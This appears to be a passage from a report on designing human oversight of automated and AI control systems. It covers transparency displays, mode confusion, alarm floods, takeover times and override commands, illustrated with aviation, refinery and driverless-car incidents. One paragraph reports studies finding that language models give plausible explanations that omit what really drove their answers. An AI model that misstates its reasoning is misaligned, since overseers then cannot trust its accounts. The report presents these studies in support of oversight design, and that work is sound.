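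An operator who sees only a low confidence figure also doesn't know what to check. "Somewhat confident" would be more useful with a reason, such as "two wind forecasts differ by 200 megawatts", because the operator could then look up the latest wind readings.

### Control rooms and ships

A few of the experiments involved trained professionals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators. In the first two, the automation consisted of individual controllers, interlocks and protective functions. The displays showed what these were doing, with some of the information beside the equipment they controlled, and crews also received messages about automatic actions.

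The crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the process and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, software carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant. Separate displays showed its current step, its planned actions and what it had done so far. The displays didn't improve crews' awareness or how well they achieved their goals, and crews who had them noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks. They may have had too little attention left for the plant while they followed the software on another screen. This experiment changed both the kind of automation and the place where its activity appeared, so either could have caused the trouble. It is still the closest of the three to an AI that runs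 a grid, and a company should take it as a warning against putting the AI's reasoning on a separate screen.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision-avoidance system showed them. More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. This is good evidence that professionals can understand such displays, but interpreting a display is easier than noticing that the system behind it is wrong.

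Telling people beforehand what a system takes into account can also help. In an earlier experiment on ship collisions, students followed an aid's advice 71 percent of the time, although it was right 87 percent of the time. They were particularly reluctant when it told them to turn left, against the usual rule of passing behind the other ship. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, made the aid consider the collision rules as well and told participants about the change. Participants followed it more often and kept their ships safer. Part of the benefit may have come from the changed advice, because the explanation was introduced at the same time. In a second experiment, confidence estimates again made no difference.

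### Where the evidence agrees

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. Transparency generally helped people who responded to proposals and people who supervised automation and could step in. For people who only watched, the results were unclear. Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, and their findings were mixed. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which Pharmer and colleagues summarise, found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also found that people depended more on the automation.

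The studies fairly consistently find that transparency helps people use good advice, but their findings on bad advice are mixed. Three of the experiments in the 2022 review found that people rejected wrong proposals more often when the system was more transparent, while the pooled vehicle experiments found no such improvement.

Both groups of studies probably make people look more watchful than they would be at work. The advice was wrong in 37.5 percent of Mercado and colleagues' missions and in 20 to 25 percent of the later vehicle missions. Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, such as the one in 100 in the earlier grid example. Only four of the 17 reviewed studies used people with relevant expertise, and in two of those they were ordinary car drivers.

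The experiments also provide little evidence about which information helped operators. All 17 compared less information with more, usually by adding one level on top of another, so a benefit at level 3 might depend on the reasons shown at level 2. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe found that designers had put different things under the same level in different interfaces, and concluded that nobody had yet validated the three-level model. The model works well as a checklist of operators' questions, but a display that answers all of them may still not help.

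### Three things called explanation

Designers often use the word "explanation" for three kinds of display that reveal different mistakes.

| Kind of display | Grid example | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The automation's behaviour | "Line 22 moved at 14:31; waiting for confirmation on line 25" | Wrong equipment, a stalled sequence, an action nobody expected |
| The limits of the work itself | Every line's loading under the plan, drawn against its limit | A plan that breaks a limit |
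| The model's output | "Wind forecast: 70 percent of the score for this plan" | A model that relies on an odd input |

The nuclear experiments tested displays of the automation's behaviour. These displays make it easier to notice when a controller does something unexpected, but a bad plan that the AI carries out perfectly will look normal on them.

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, aims to show operators the limits they must work within. Designers identify the physical and operational relationships that govern a task and display them as visual features that people can read at a glance, such as the thickness of a line. One such display for air traffic control shades every combination of speed and heading that would bring a given aircraft too close to another. When software recommends a new heading, the controller can see whether it falls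 in a shaded area without needing to know how the software chose it.

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological Interface Design*, tested a display of this type with 16 participants who monitored automated advice and could intervene whenever they wanted. In a complex traffic scenario, it significantly improved their ability to detect and diagnose faults. But with the display, participants also tended to take control from the automation whether or not anything was wrong, perhaps because they could see other solutions. In a control room, operators might therefore refuse good plans and do more work by hand. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe another air-traffic experiment, in which participants who judged more transparent advice had fewer conflicts between aircraft.

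For the grid, the equivalent would be a diagram that an ordinary power-flow simulator draws from live measurements and the current maintenance schedule. With line 20 out of service, the diagram might show line 19 at 1.12 when the AI had projected 0.93, and the operator would see the contradiction at once. The diagram has to get its data separately from the AI, because if both used the same outdated schedule, both would give the same wrong result.

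Some models are simple enough for people to read directly. For the rest, developers explain an output by building a second, simpler account of what the model did, for example by estimating how much each input affected the result. Skraaning and colleagues note that these methods were originally meant for AI developers, who want to know whether a model has learned something nonsensical. An operator with twenty minutes needs to know whether this plan is safe now. Knowing that the wind forecast made up 70 percent of a score isn't enough to judge that, because the forecast itself may be wrong.

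Displays that show the work's limits have the strongest case for helping operators detect wrong advice. The evidence from Borst and colleagues is only one small experiment, but there is also reason to expect the result, because such a display lets operators compare the advice with something other than the AI's own account.

### Overload, persuasion and invented reasons

Giving operators more information has mostly not increased their measured workload, though designers sometimes worry that it will overload them. Only two studies in the 2022 review found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. The rest of the studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction, perhaps because the display saved people some mental work.

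However, those workload measures can miss a loss of attention. The nuclear crews in the third experiment reported no extra workload even though they noticed fewer problems in the plant. Studies in which students judge one proposal at a time can't show this loss either, because the students have no other task to neglect. The sensible response is to put the information on displays that operators already use, as graphics where possible, and then measure what operators stop noticing as well as how busy they feel.

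A better-supported objection is that explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In one of the reviewed experiments, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the system was more transparent. They may have been working more efficiently, or they may have relied on the display instead of checking.

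Some explanations can reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. They followed less of its wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. An operator may need ten minutes to verify a paragraph about why line 19 will be fine, but only a few seconds to check a diagram of its loading, and so is more likely to check the diagram.

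Language models add the problem that their stated reasons may not be their real ones. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But an operator still can't tell from a fluent explanation whether it gives the model's real reasons.

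Operators can often do without a true explanation of how the model reached its output. A simulator can check a claim about the grid, such as "line 31 will reach 1.08 at 15:00", no matter how the model arrived at it. An assistant that answers questions about alarms could link each statement to the alarm or reading it refers to. Ordinary software outside the model can also record which data the model received and when, and this record is more reliable than the model's own account of which data it used.

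After an accident, investigators need to know the real reasons for the AI's actions to work out why the system failed and whether it will fail again. If nobody can recover those reasons from a model, a company has grounds to keep that model away from its most dangerous actions or to use a simpler model for them.

### What to show and what to leave out

A designer can sort the information by asking what the operator would get wrong without it. The productivity-software guideline "show contextually relevant information" leaves that question open. For the grid AI, the answer might be:

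| Place | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always on screen | Current and proposed actions, goal, deadline | The operator can't supervise an action without knowing about it |
| Always on screen | The projected result and the worst side effect, drawn on the grid diagram | The benefit alone makes a plan look safer than it is |
| Always on screen | Any assumption that conflicts with live data or the maintenance schedule | People easily overlook an omission |
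| Appears automatically | The range of outcomes, when it crosses a limit | Uncertainty matters most when it could change the decision |
| On demand | Rejected alternatives, full list of inputs, earlier actions | Useful for a closer look, but too much to read every time |
| Left out | Uncalibrated confidence figures, scores for each input, reasons that nobody can check | They can increase agreement without helping anyone find a mistake |

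Operators should not have to click to see the information they need to catch a serious error. Participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' study left the details closed on more than half of their missions, including many on which a mistake would have had worse consequences for them. The system should therefore show the evidence automatically when an action affects critical equipment, even if the AI is confident and the plan looks routine.

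*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes a framework for autonomous ships that would estimate a remote operator's state and adjust what the system explains, and when. This might avoid overloading the operator, but it could also hide something important if the estimate is wrong, and a screen that keeps changing is harder to learn. Rules based on the equipment and the state of the grid are cruder, but an operator can predict them.

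The display should also show only as much as the operator has time to read. An operator with twenty minutes can work through all three levels. If there are only twenty seconds, the display should show just the action, its worst likely result and the time left, and the system should check the assumptions automatically because nobody will read them. When automation acts faster than anyone could respond, showing its reasoning live does not help the operator. The display can instead show afterwards what the automation did, as long as faults and mode changes still produce a clear signal.

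Operators need to be able to act on what they see. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes understanding a system from having the authority and the means to intervene. For example, if the display warns that the AI's plan assumes line 20 is in service, the operator should be able to correct that assumption on the display and have the AI recalculate, without rejecting the whole plan and phoning someone to explain why.

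## Signalling mode changes, limits and requests to take over

Suppose the grid AI may switch lines four times in a shift, after which it can only propose actions. It uses its fourth action at 16:10, while the operator is on the phone. At 16:40 another line begins to overload, and the AI displays a sound plan on the screen. It has carried out such plans all afternoon, so the operator expects it to carry out this one too. But the AI is now waiting for approval that nobody gives, and the line disconnects.

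### Mode confusion

At 16:10 the AI changed mode. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input, which in this case was the operator's silence. An operator makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats such errors as joint breakdowns of person and machine, because they require both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently in different modes.

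In a study for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) surveyed airline pilots about the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, and ran an experiment to test how well pilots understood and kept track of it. Pilots mostly managed routine flying. They had difficulty mainly in unusual situations when time was short, and they lost track of the active mode or had never fully understood how the modes worked.

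On older devices, the mode changed only when somebody changed it, so users could keep track of it by remembering their last action. Cockpit automation also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. Pilots therefore have to keep checking the mode even when they have not touched the controls.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather. A captain in training was flying, an instructor sat beside him and a third pilot observed. The aircraft's autopilot controlled the flight path, and the autothrottle controlled engine thrust, normally to hold a selected speed.

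The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Together with the slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the report gives this sequence:

| Event | What the automation did | What the cockpit showed | What the crew believed or did |
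|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is too high, so the trainee selects "flight level change" to descend faster | Began a climb, because the selected altitude was above the aircraft | The name of the new mode | The trainee wanted a descent and didn't announce the mode. The instructor was busy with the flaps. |
| The trainee disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle changed to HOLD and stopped controlling speed | "HOLD" in green | Nobody noticed. The trainee expected automatic speed control to resume. |
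| The trainee asks for his flight director (steering guidance) off | The autothrottle stayed in HOLD, because the two pilots' flight directors were never off at the same moment | "HOLD" | The crew didn't restore speed control |
| The aircraft passes 500 feet | Thrust stayed at idle | 137 knots and falling, with a descent of 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700 | Nobody abandoned the approach |
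| The aircraft passes 90 feet | Thrust was still at idle | 110 knots | The instructor called "speed" and added thrust, too late |

The aircraft hit a seawall just before the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. According to an investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the climb had begun because the trainee had selected an altitude of 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case the crew had to abandon the landing, and had apparently forgotten doing so.

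All three pilots told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the approach speed. Cox, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, explains that the autothrottle had a wake-up function, which would normally engage it and restore the speed if the speed fell about 8 knots below a reference value for one second. But this function didn't work in HOLD mode. Many other 777 pilots didn't know about the exception either. The manual was unclear, the training slides omitted the exception, and the simulator lesson demonstrated the function without showing when it would fail. One instructor had encountered the exception himself and taught it to his students, including the accident pilot, but the airline never added it to its manuals.

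The display accurately showed the autothrottle's state throughout, but "HOLD" did not indicate that nothing was controlling the speed. A pilot could easily take the word to mean that the system was holding the speed.

A clearer message might not have prevented the accident. The runway was in full view, lights beside it showed that the aircraft was too low, and 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and the instructor adding thrust. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. Among the contributing factors, it listed fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which the manuals and training described poorly. Asiana also encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, so they got little practice flying without it.

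The aircraft's low-speed alert was little help because its designers had meant it to prevent stalls during cruise, when a crew has enough height to recover. The NTSB suggested that an alert for landing may need to account for height and engine response time as well as speed. The control column began to shake as a stall warning only at 46 feet, according to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*.

### Announcing changes that nobody commanded

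When operators select a mode themselves, a quiet confirmation is usually enough. They need a stronger signal when the automation changes mode by itself or when their own action has an unintended side effect. For example, the trainee pilot on the Asiana flight moved the thrust levers deliberately but did not mean to switch off speed control.

The message should describe the practical consequence, particularly any task that the automation has stopped doing. It should also give the cause and explain how to restore the function. For the grid AI, messages might look like this:

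| Change | Weak message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| The AI uses its last permitted action | "ADVISORY" | "AI has stopped switching lines. It will only propose until the supervisor resets the limit." |
| Two sensors disagree | "CHECK FAIL" | "AI is not protecting line 31. Its two current readings differ by 9 percent." |
| An operator edits a plan, which suspends the AI at that substation | "MANUAL" | "You control Substation 14. AI will not relieve overloads there until you return it." |

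The message should appear beside the affected reading and stay there while the condition lasts. If the automation stops a task that somebody must take over immediately, the system should add a sound and keep signalling until someone accepts it. An acknowledgement shows only that someone pressed a button, so the display should also name who now has the task.

Designers should try to remove exceptions before writing messages about them. If a safeguard works in every mode except one, operators will probably forget the exception. The NTSB called for a simpler design as well as better training, and asked the FAA to require Boeing to improve 777 crews' understanding of autothrottle modes.

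### Automation that hides a growing fault

An automatic controller can also stay in the same mode while the situation gets worse. In February 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further left, while the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, its correction disappeared, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. US investigators concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

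Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden fault. When the automation disconnects, the operator must suddenly make the whole correction that the automation had built up gradually, without having seen why it was necessary.

The display should therefore show the controller's effort as well as its result. In the 747, the position of the control wheel was a better sign of trouble than the angle of the wings. The display should also mark the usual effort for the same conditions, because a cooling fan running at 80 percent may be normal in July and suspicious in January.

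Operators also need to know when the margin will run out. A simple estimate is

time remaining = remaining capacity / rate at which the controller is using it

Suppose the grid AI has four useful switching actions left on one corridor and uses one every 15 minutes, so it will run out in an hour. The operator needs 35 minutes to take over, 25 to understand how the network reached its present state and 10 to arrange a different remedy. A warning with two actions left gives only 30 minutes' notice, so the system must warn the operator while three remain, even though every line is still within its limit.

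This estimate assumes the problem grows steadily. Many faults accelerate, so the system should update the estimate continually and warn earlier when the trend is uncertain.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover time come from automated driving, where researchers let a simulated car drive itself, ask the person to take control and time the response. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019. Average times in individual conditions ranged from about 0.7 to 20 seconds, and the overall mean was a little under 3 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were using a handheld device.

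The overall mean takeover time can mislead designers because many of the experiments used emergencies that required quick responses, and because averages don't show how slow some individuals are. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over without any emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some were taking their time and could have responded faster, but a system that allows everyone only 3 seconds would clearly be unsafe.

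After taking back the wheel, drivers also need time to regain good control of the car. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed control back.

Understanding a situation takes time because some of the necessary information is only visible as things change. A driver can see where a car is at a glance, for example, but has to watch it for a while to judge how fast it is approaching. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people videos of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their memory of the other cars' positions stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

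These times don't transfer directly to a control room. A grid usually changes more slowly than traffic, but its operator has more to understand, including what the AI has already tried. A company's time budget should be based on how long its own operators take to choose a correct action. The time they take to click "take control" is easier to measure but much too short to use for the budget.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weak point in ships supervised from shore, where potentially unsafe operator actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An automated system that hands over control because an emergency has begun combines both, so it should notify the operator early enough to start looking at the situation before having to take over. The notice should give the reason for the handover, the deadline, what the automation has already done, and what it will do if nobody responds.

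### Alarms share one operator

These warnings compete for the same person's attention, even if each is reasonable by itself. An AI supplier may test its alerts in a quiet room, while the operator receives them along with alarms from pumps, breakers and fire detectors.

Two widely used guides give targets for this combined load: EEMUA 191, from a British association of engineering equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation.

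| Measure, per operator | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable average in normal operation | Fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes | About 150 a day, or one per 10 minutes |
| Upper end of the manageable range | About one per 5 minutes | About 300 a day, or two per 10 minutes |
| After a disturbance | Under 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable, and over 100 is excessive | A flood begins at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and floods should fill less than 1 percent of the time |

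These figures are rules of thumb from industrial experience, so 149 alarms a day isn't guaranteed to be safe. Averages can also fail to show bursts. A control room with 144 alarms a day meets the daily target even if they all arrive within one hour.

Operators faced a severe burst of alarms before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning. A valve then stayed shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no way out. The operators dealt with the symptoms for hours without finding the cause. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the current ISA-18.2 threshold for an alarm flood.

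About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously. The regulator criticised the poor ranking of the alarms and the lack of a display giving an overview of the process. An overview of how much liquid entered and left each vessel could have exposed the closed valve by showing that liquid was accumulating. Fewer alarms alone might not have exposed it, since the valve's indicator was wrong.

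ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. A routine mode change therefore belongs on the status display, and an AI's report that it has finished a task belongs in a log. When one fault triggers thirty alarms, the system can group them under their probable cause, but the operator should still be able to view each alarm because the grouping may be wrong.

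### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a dangerous event is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99 percent of these events and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. The share of alarms that are true is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09

Only about 9 percent of the alarms are true. In 100,000 checks, the detector finds 99 of the 100 events. It also raises 999 false alarms, which is 1 percent of the 99,900 checks without an event.

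| Detector | True alarms in 100,000 checks | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every event | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Better detection barely helps because the detector already finds nearly every event. Requiring two detectors to agree helps a great deal, but only if their errors are independent. Two models trained on the same data or using the same sensor may well make the same mistake.

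If the original detector checks once a minute, it raises about 16 alarms a day. Twenty such detectors would raise about 316 a day, of which 288 would be false. The total would exceed the upper ISA-18.2 figure even without alarms from the plant's other equipment. An operator who learns that ten in eleven alarms are false will, fairly sensibly, answer them more slowly.

Raising the threshold isn't always right, because a missed event may do far more harm than ten needless checks. The system could instead quietly prompt the operator to look at a trend while the evidence is weak, and keep the audible alarm for stronger evidence. It should show what triggered the prompt, so that the operator can dismiss a false one in five seconds instead of five minutes.

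### Testing AI support during an alarm flood

AI could also help operators respond to alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23. The first group worked with unfiltered alarms, and the second had a system that removed the less important ones. The third group had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI that supported their decisions. Comparing the third and fourth groups separates the effect of the AI from the effects of the filtered alarms and procedures.

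Only the hardest of the three scenarios included an alarm flood. In that scenario, the cooling water system failed, and only a worker out in the plant could repair it. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until the worker repaired the cooling system. This is a realistic test of supervision because control-room staff often have to keep a process stable while someone else fixes the fault.

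In the other two scenarios, the researchers separately timed how long participants took to switch a valve to manual and how long they took to make the correct adjustment or switch to the backup supply. The driving studies suggest that this distinction matters, because an AI could speed up the switch to manual without speeding up the corrective action.

The researchers mainly wanted to predict whether an operator would respond correctly, using records that a plant already keeps, such as which displays the operator opened and which alarms they acknowledged or silenced. Some of these measures had predictive value. A supervisor could use the predictions to send help early, without fitting operators with eye trackers. But students who expect a fault within minutes are more alert than operators on a quiet night shift, so a plant would need to test the predictions on its own staff.

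### When the system doesn't recognise the problem

An AI can ask for help only if it detects that it needs it. Suppose a grid AI leaves its operating conditions 1,000 times and detects this in 900 cases. If operators respond properly to 95 percent of its requests, they handle 855 cases and miss 45. A perfect alarm display could prevent those 45 misses, but it would not help in the other 100 cases, because the AI makes no request.

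According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its driverless taxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

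Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated its cars' software so that they would recognise construction zones better, slow down when they might be in one, and get more help from remote staff if they entered one. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

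Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents, and by its own count its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a good average record does not rule out a dangerous weakness in one unusual situation.

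Adding remote staff would not solve this problem by itself. On autonomous ships, some shore operators monitor the incoming information and decide for themselves when to take over, while others wait for the system to alert them. Operators who wait for an alert will not get one if the system detects nothing wrong.

The warning therefore has to come partly from outside the AI. A road authority's list of planned closures can keep cars off a ramp even if they misread the signs, and Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned work. A central monitor could block a stretch of road for the whole fleet after one car entered a closure there, which might have stopped some of the seven cars in May. In the grid control room, the maintenance schedule and a separate simulator could provide this outside warning.

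Designers can also make the AI stop by default, so that it acts only if it has fresh evidence before each action that it is still within its operating conditions. For the grid AI, this evidence could be a current maintenance schedule, sensor readings that agree and a recent forecast. The AI would stop more often for harmless reasons, such as a late data feed, and each stop would hand work to an operator who might not be ready for it. This approach also needs a reliable way to decide when to stop and a safe way to do it, since a car on a freeway can't simply stop in its lane.

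## Giving the operator ways to stop, correct and take over

An operator who disagrees with the AI may want it to wait, drop one plan or hand over a whole substation. If a single "override" button has to cover all three, someone who presses it in a hurry may get a result they didn't intend.

### Six commands

| Command | Grid example | Actions already under way | What the interface must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
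| Pause | "Wait while I phone the crew" | The sequence halts at the next step where the network can safely stay | Where it halted, how long it can stay there and what restarts it |
| Reject one action | Refuse the plan for lines 22 and 25 | The system cancels a plan that hasn't started, or offers to finish or reverse one that has | The plan is cancelled and line 31 still needs a remedy |
| Narrow the scope | No AI switching at Substation 14 today | Sequences there run to a safe stopping point, and work elsewhere continues | The new boundary, who set it and when it expires |
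| Correct an input or goal | "Line 20 is out of service" | The AI pauses and recalculates, and earlier approvals lapse | The AI is using the new value, and how the plan has changed |
| Take manual control | The operator switches Substation 14 by hand | The AI sends no more commands there | Every task the AI has dropped and any it still performs |
| Move to a safe state | Return to the last secure arrangement | A prepared sequence replaces the current one | Progress, then measurements showing that the network has arrived |

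Most of these commands leave the original problem unsolved. After a pause, line 31 is still heading for 1.08, and the display has to show that nobody is dealing with it. The system can also propose a rejected plan again two minutes later, because the forecast behind it hasn't changed. It should keep the plan rejected until something relevant changes, unlike MCAS, which started again five seconds after each correction.

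*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that a person's correction must change the outcome. If a doctor revises an AI's diagnosis, for example, the system has to use the revised version. In a control room, confirmation that a correction took effect should come from the equipment. A "command sent" message is weak evidence that a breaker has opened. At Milford Haven, operators lost hours because their screen showed a valve as open when it was shut.

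### Stopping halfway through

Pausing partway through a change can be risky, because a power network can be in a worse state between two steps than before or after them. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a standard test network with five connection points. A cheaper arrangement required changing both the switches and the generators' output. Changing the generators' output first pushed one line to 112 percent of its limit, while switching first pushed a different line to 105 percent.

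Their solution is to move the generators to an intermediate output that is safe under both switch arrangements, change the switches, and then move the generators to their final output. This takes three actions instead of two, but every step stays within the lines' limits, so an operator could pause after any of them. Some pairs of arrangements have no safe generator output in common, so the network has to pass through other arrangements on the way, and some targets may be unreachable.

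The same thing can happen with the plan to move lines 22 and 25. These are invented loadings for 15:00:

| State of the switches | Line 31 | Line 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither line moved | 1.08 | 0.74 |
| Only line 22 moved | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| Both lines moved | 0.91 | 0.93 |

If the operator stops the AI after line 22 has moved, the grid is left with a 15 percent overload instead of an 8 percent one. Suppose protective equipment disconnects line 19 after 15 minutes at that loading. Finishing the change by moving line 25 takes 2 minutes, so the operator has 13 minutes to decide to do that. Moving line 22 back takes 12 minutes because its switch must cool first, so the operator has only 3 minutes to decide to go back.

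Finishing the plan can also be wrong. If the operator stopped the AI because a crew had just taken line 20 out of service, the completed plan would leave line 19 at 1.12. The operator would have to go back and cut a power station's output instead, and would have less than 3 minutes to decide because the overload would be larger.

Before the sequence begins, the system should work out the consequences of stopping at each step. When the operator presses "stop", the display can then offer the choice to hold, finish or go back, with a deadline for each. The system also needs a default in case the operator doesn't choose. The operator still needs a way to stop immediately when, for example, a worker is standing beside the equipment and an overloaded line is the lesser danger.

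In ordinary switchgear, too, an automatic transfer between two supplies may get stuck or misoperate if something interrupts the sequence, warns SEL, which makes protective equipment for power systems. NIH (2014), the US medical research agency, notes in a technical bulletin that tying two supplies together doubles the short-circuit current the switchgear must withstand and increases the risk to technicians. A transfer that halts with both supplies connected would prolong that risk.

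### What replaces undo

A text editor can fully undo a deletion because it has stored the earlier text. An operator can switch a breaker back, but by then demand, wind and equipment temperature have changed, and a factory that lost power has already lost its batch. So engineers have to prepare substitutes for undo before the action starts.

One substitute is to work in stages, checking the measured result of each step before ordering the next. Morsy and colleagues allow only one kind of action per step for this reason. *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020) describes a similar method for restoring power after a fault. The method operates one switch at a time because moving several together can create temporary loops that the network's protection can't handle. It also orders the steps to restore as much demand as possible at each one, so an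 interruption should leave relatively few customers without power. Where the order is flexible, the steps that are hardest to reverse should come last.

Simulation lets the operator see a mistake before it happens, provided the simulation covers every intermediate state as well as the final one. A simulation run at 14:30 may be wrong by 14:45, so the system should rerun it before each step. It will still miss anything that isn't in its data, such as work a crew hasn't reported.

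A compensating action counters a mistake without restoring the earlier state. A nurse can't take a drug back out of a patient, but can sometimes give another that blocks its effect. On the grid, if a switching mistake overloads a line, cutting a power station's output by 60 megawatts could reduce the load. This costs money and works only if the station can respond before the line disconnects, so the system should check that the station is available before switching.

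Finally, the designers need to define a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm while people work out what to do. A train can usually stop, but stopping in a burning tunnel would be dangerous. An airliner has no safe state until it lands. Switching off a power grid would cause a blackout, so its safe state might be the last arrangement that met the N-1 rule, with the AI limited to making proposals. That arrangement may no longer meet the rule an hour later. Even if a law requires a stop function, engineers still have to decide which state the system should stop in, how it gets there and how long it can stay.

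### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, at night, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which tells the automation to abandon the landing and climb. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) reconstructed the next 100 seconds:

| Time (UTC) | Crew | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | The first officer triggers the lever at about 1,070 feet. The captain tells him to disengage it. | Adds thrust |
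| 11:14:18 | Someone engages both autopilots. The first officer pushes the control column forward to descend. | Tries to climb, and within 18 seconds tilts the stabiliser almost fully nose-up |
| 11:14:48 | The crew disengages the autopilots | Leaves the stabiliser where it is |
| 11:14:57 | The first officer still can't get the nose down | Stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose further |
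| 11:15:02 | The captain takes over and pushes the column almost to its limit | |
| 11:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | |
| 11:15:45 | The aircraft has climbed steeply, stalled and hit the ground | |

Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. When the first officer pushed the column, he overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser, which has about three times their area. The autopilot treated the resulting descent as an error and corrected it with the stabiliser. According to FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he also tried the electric trim switch, which normally moves the stabiliser but didn't work while the autopilot was engaged.

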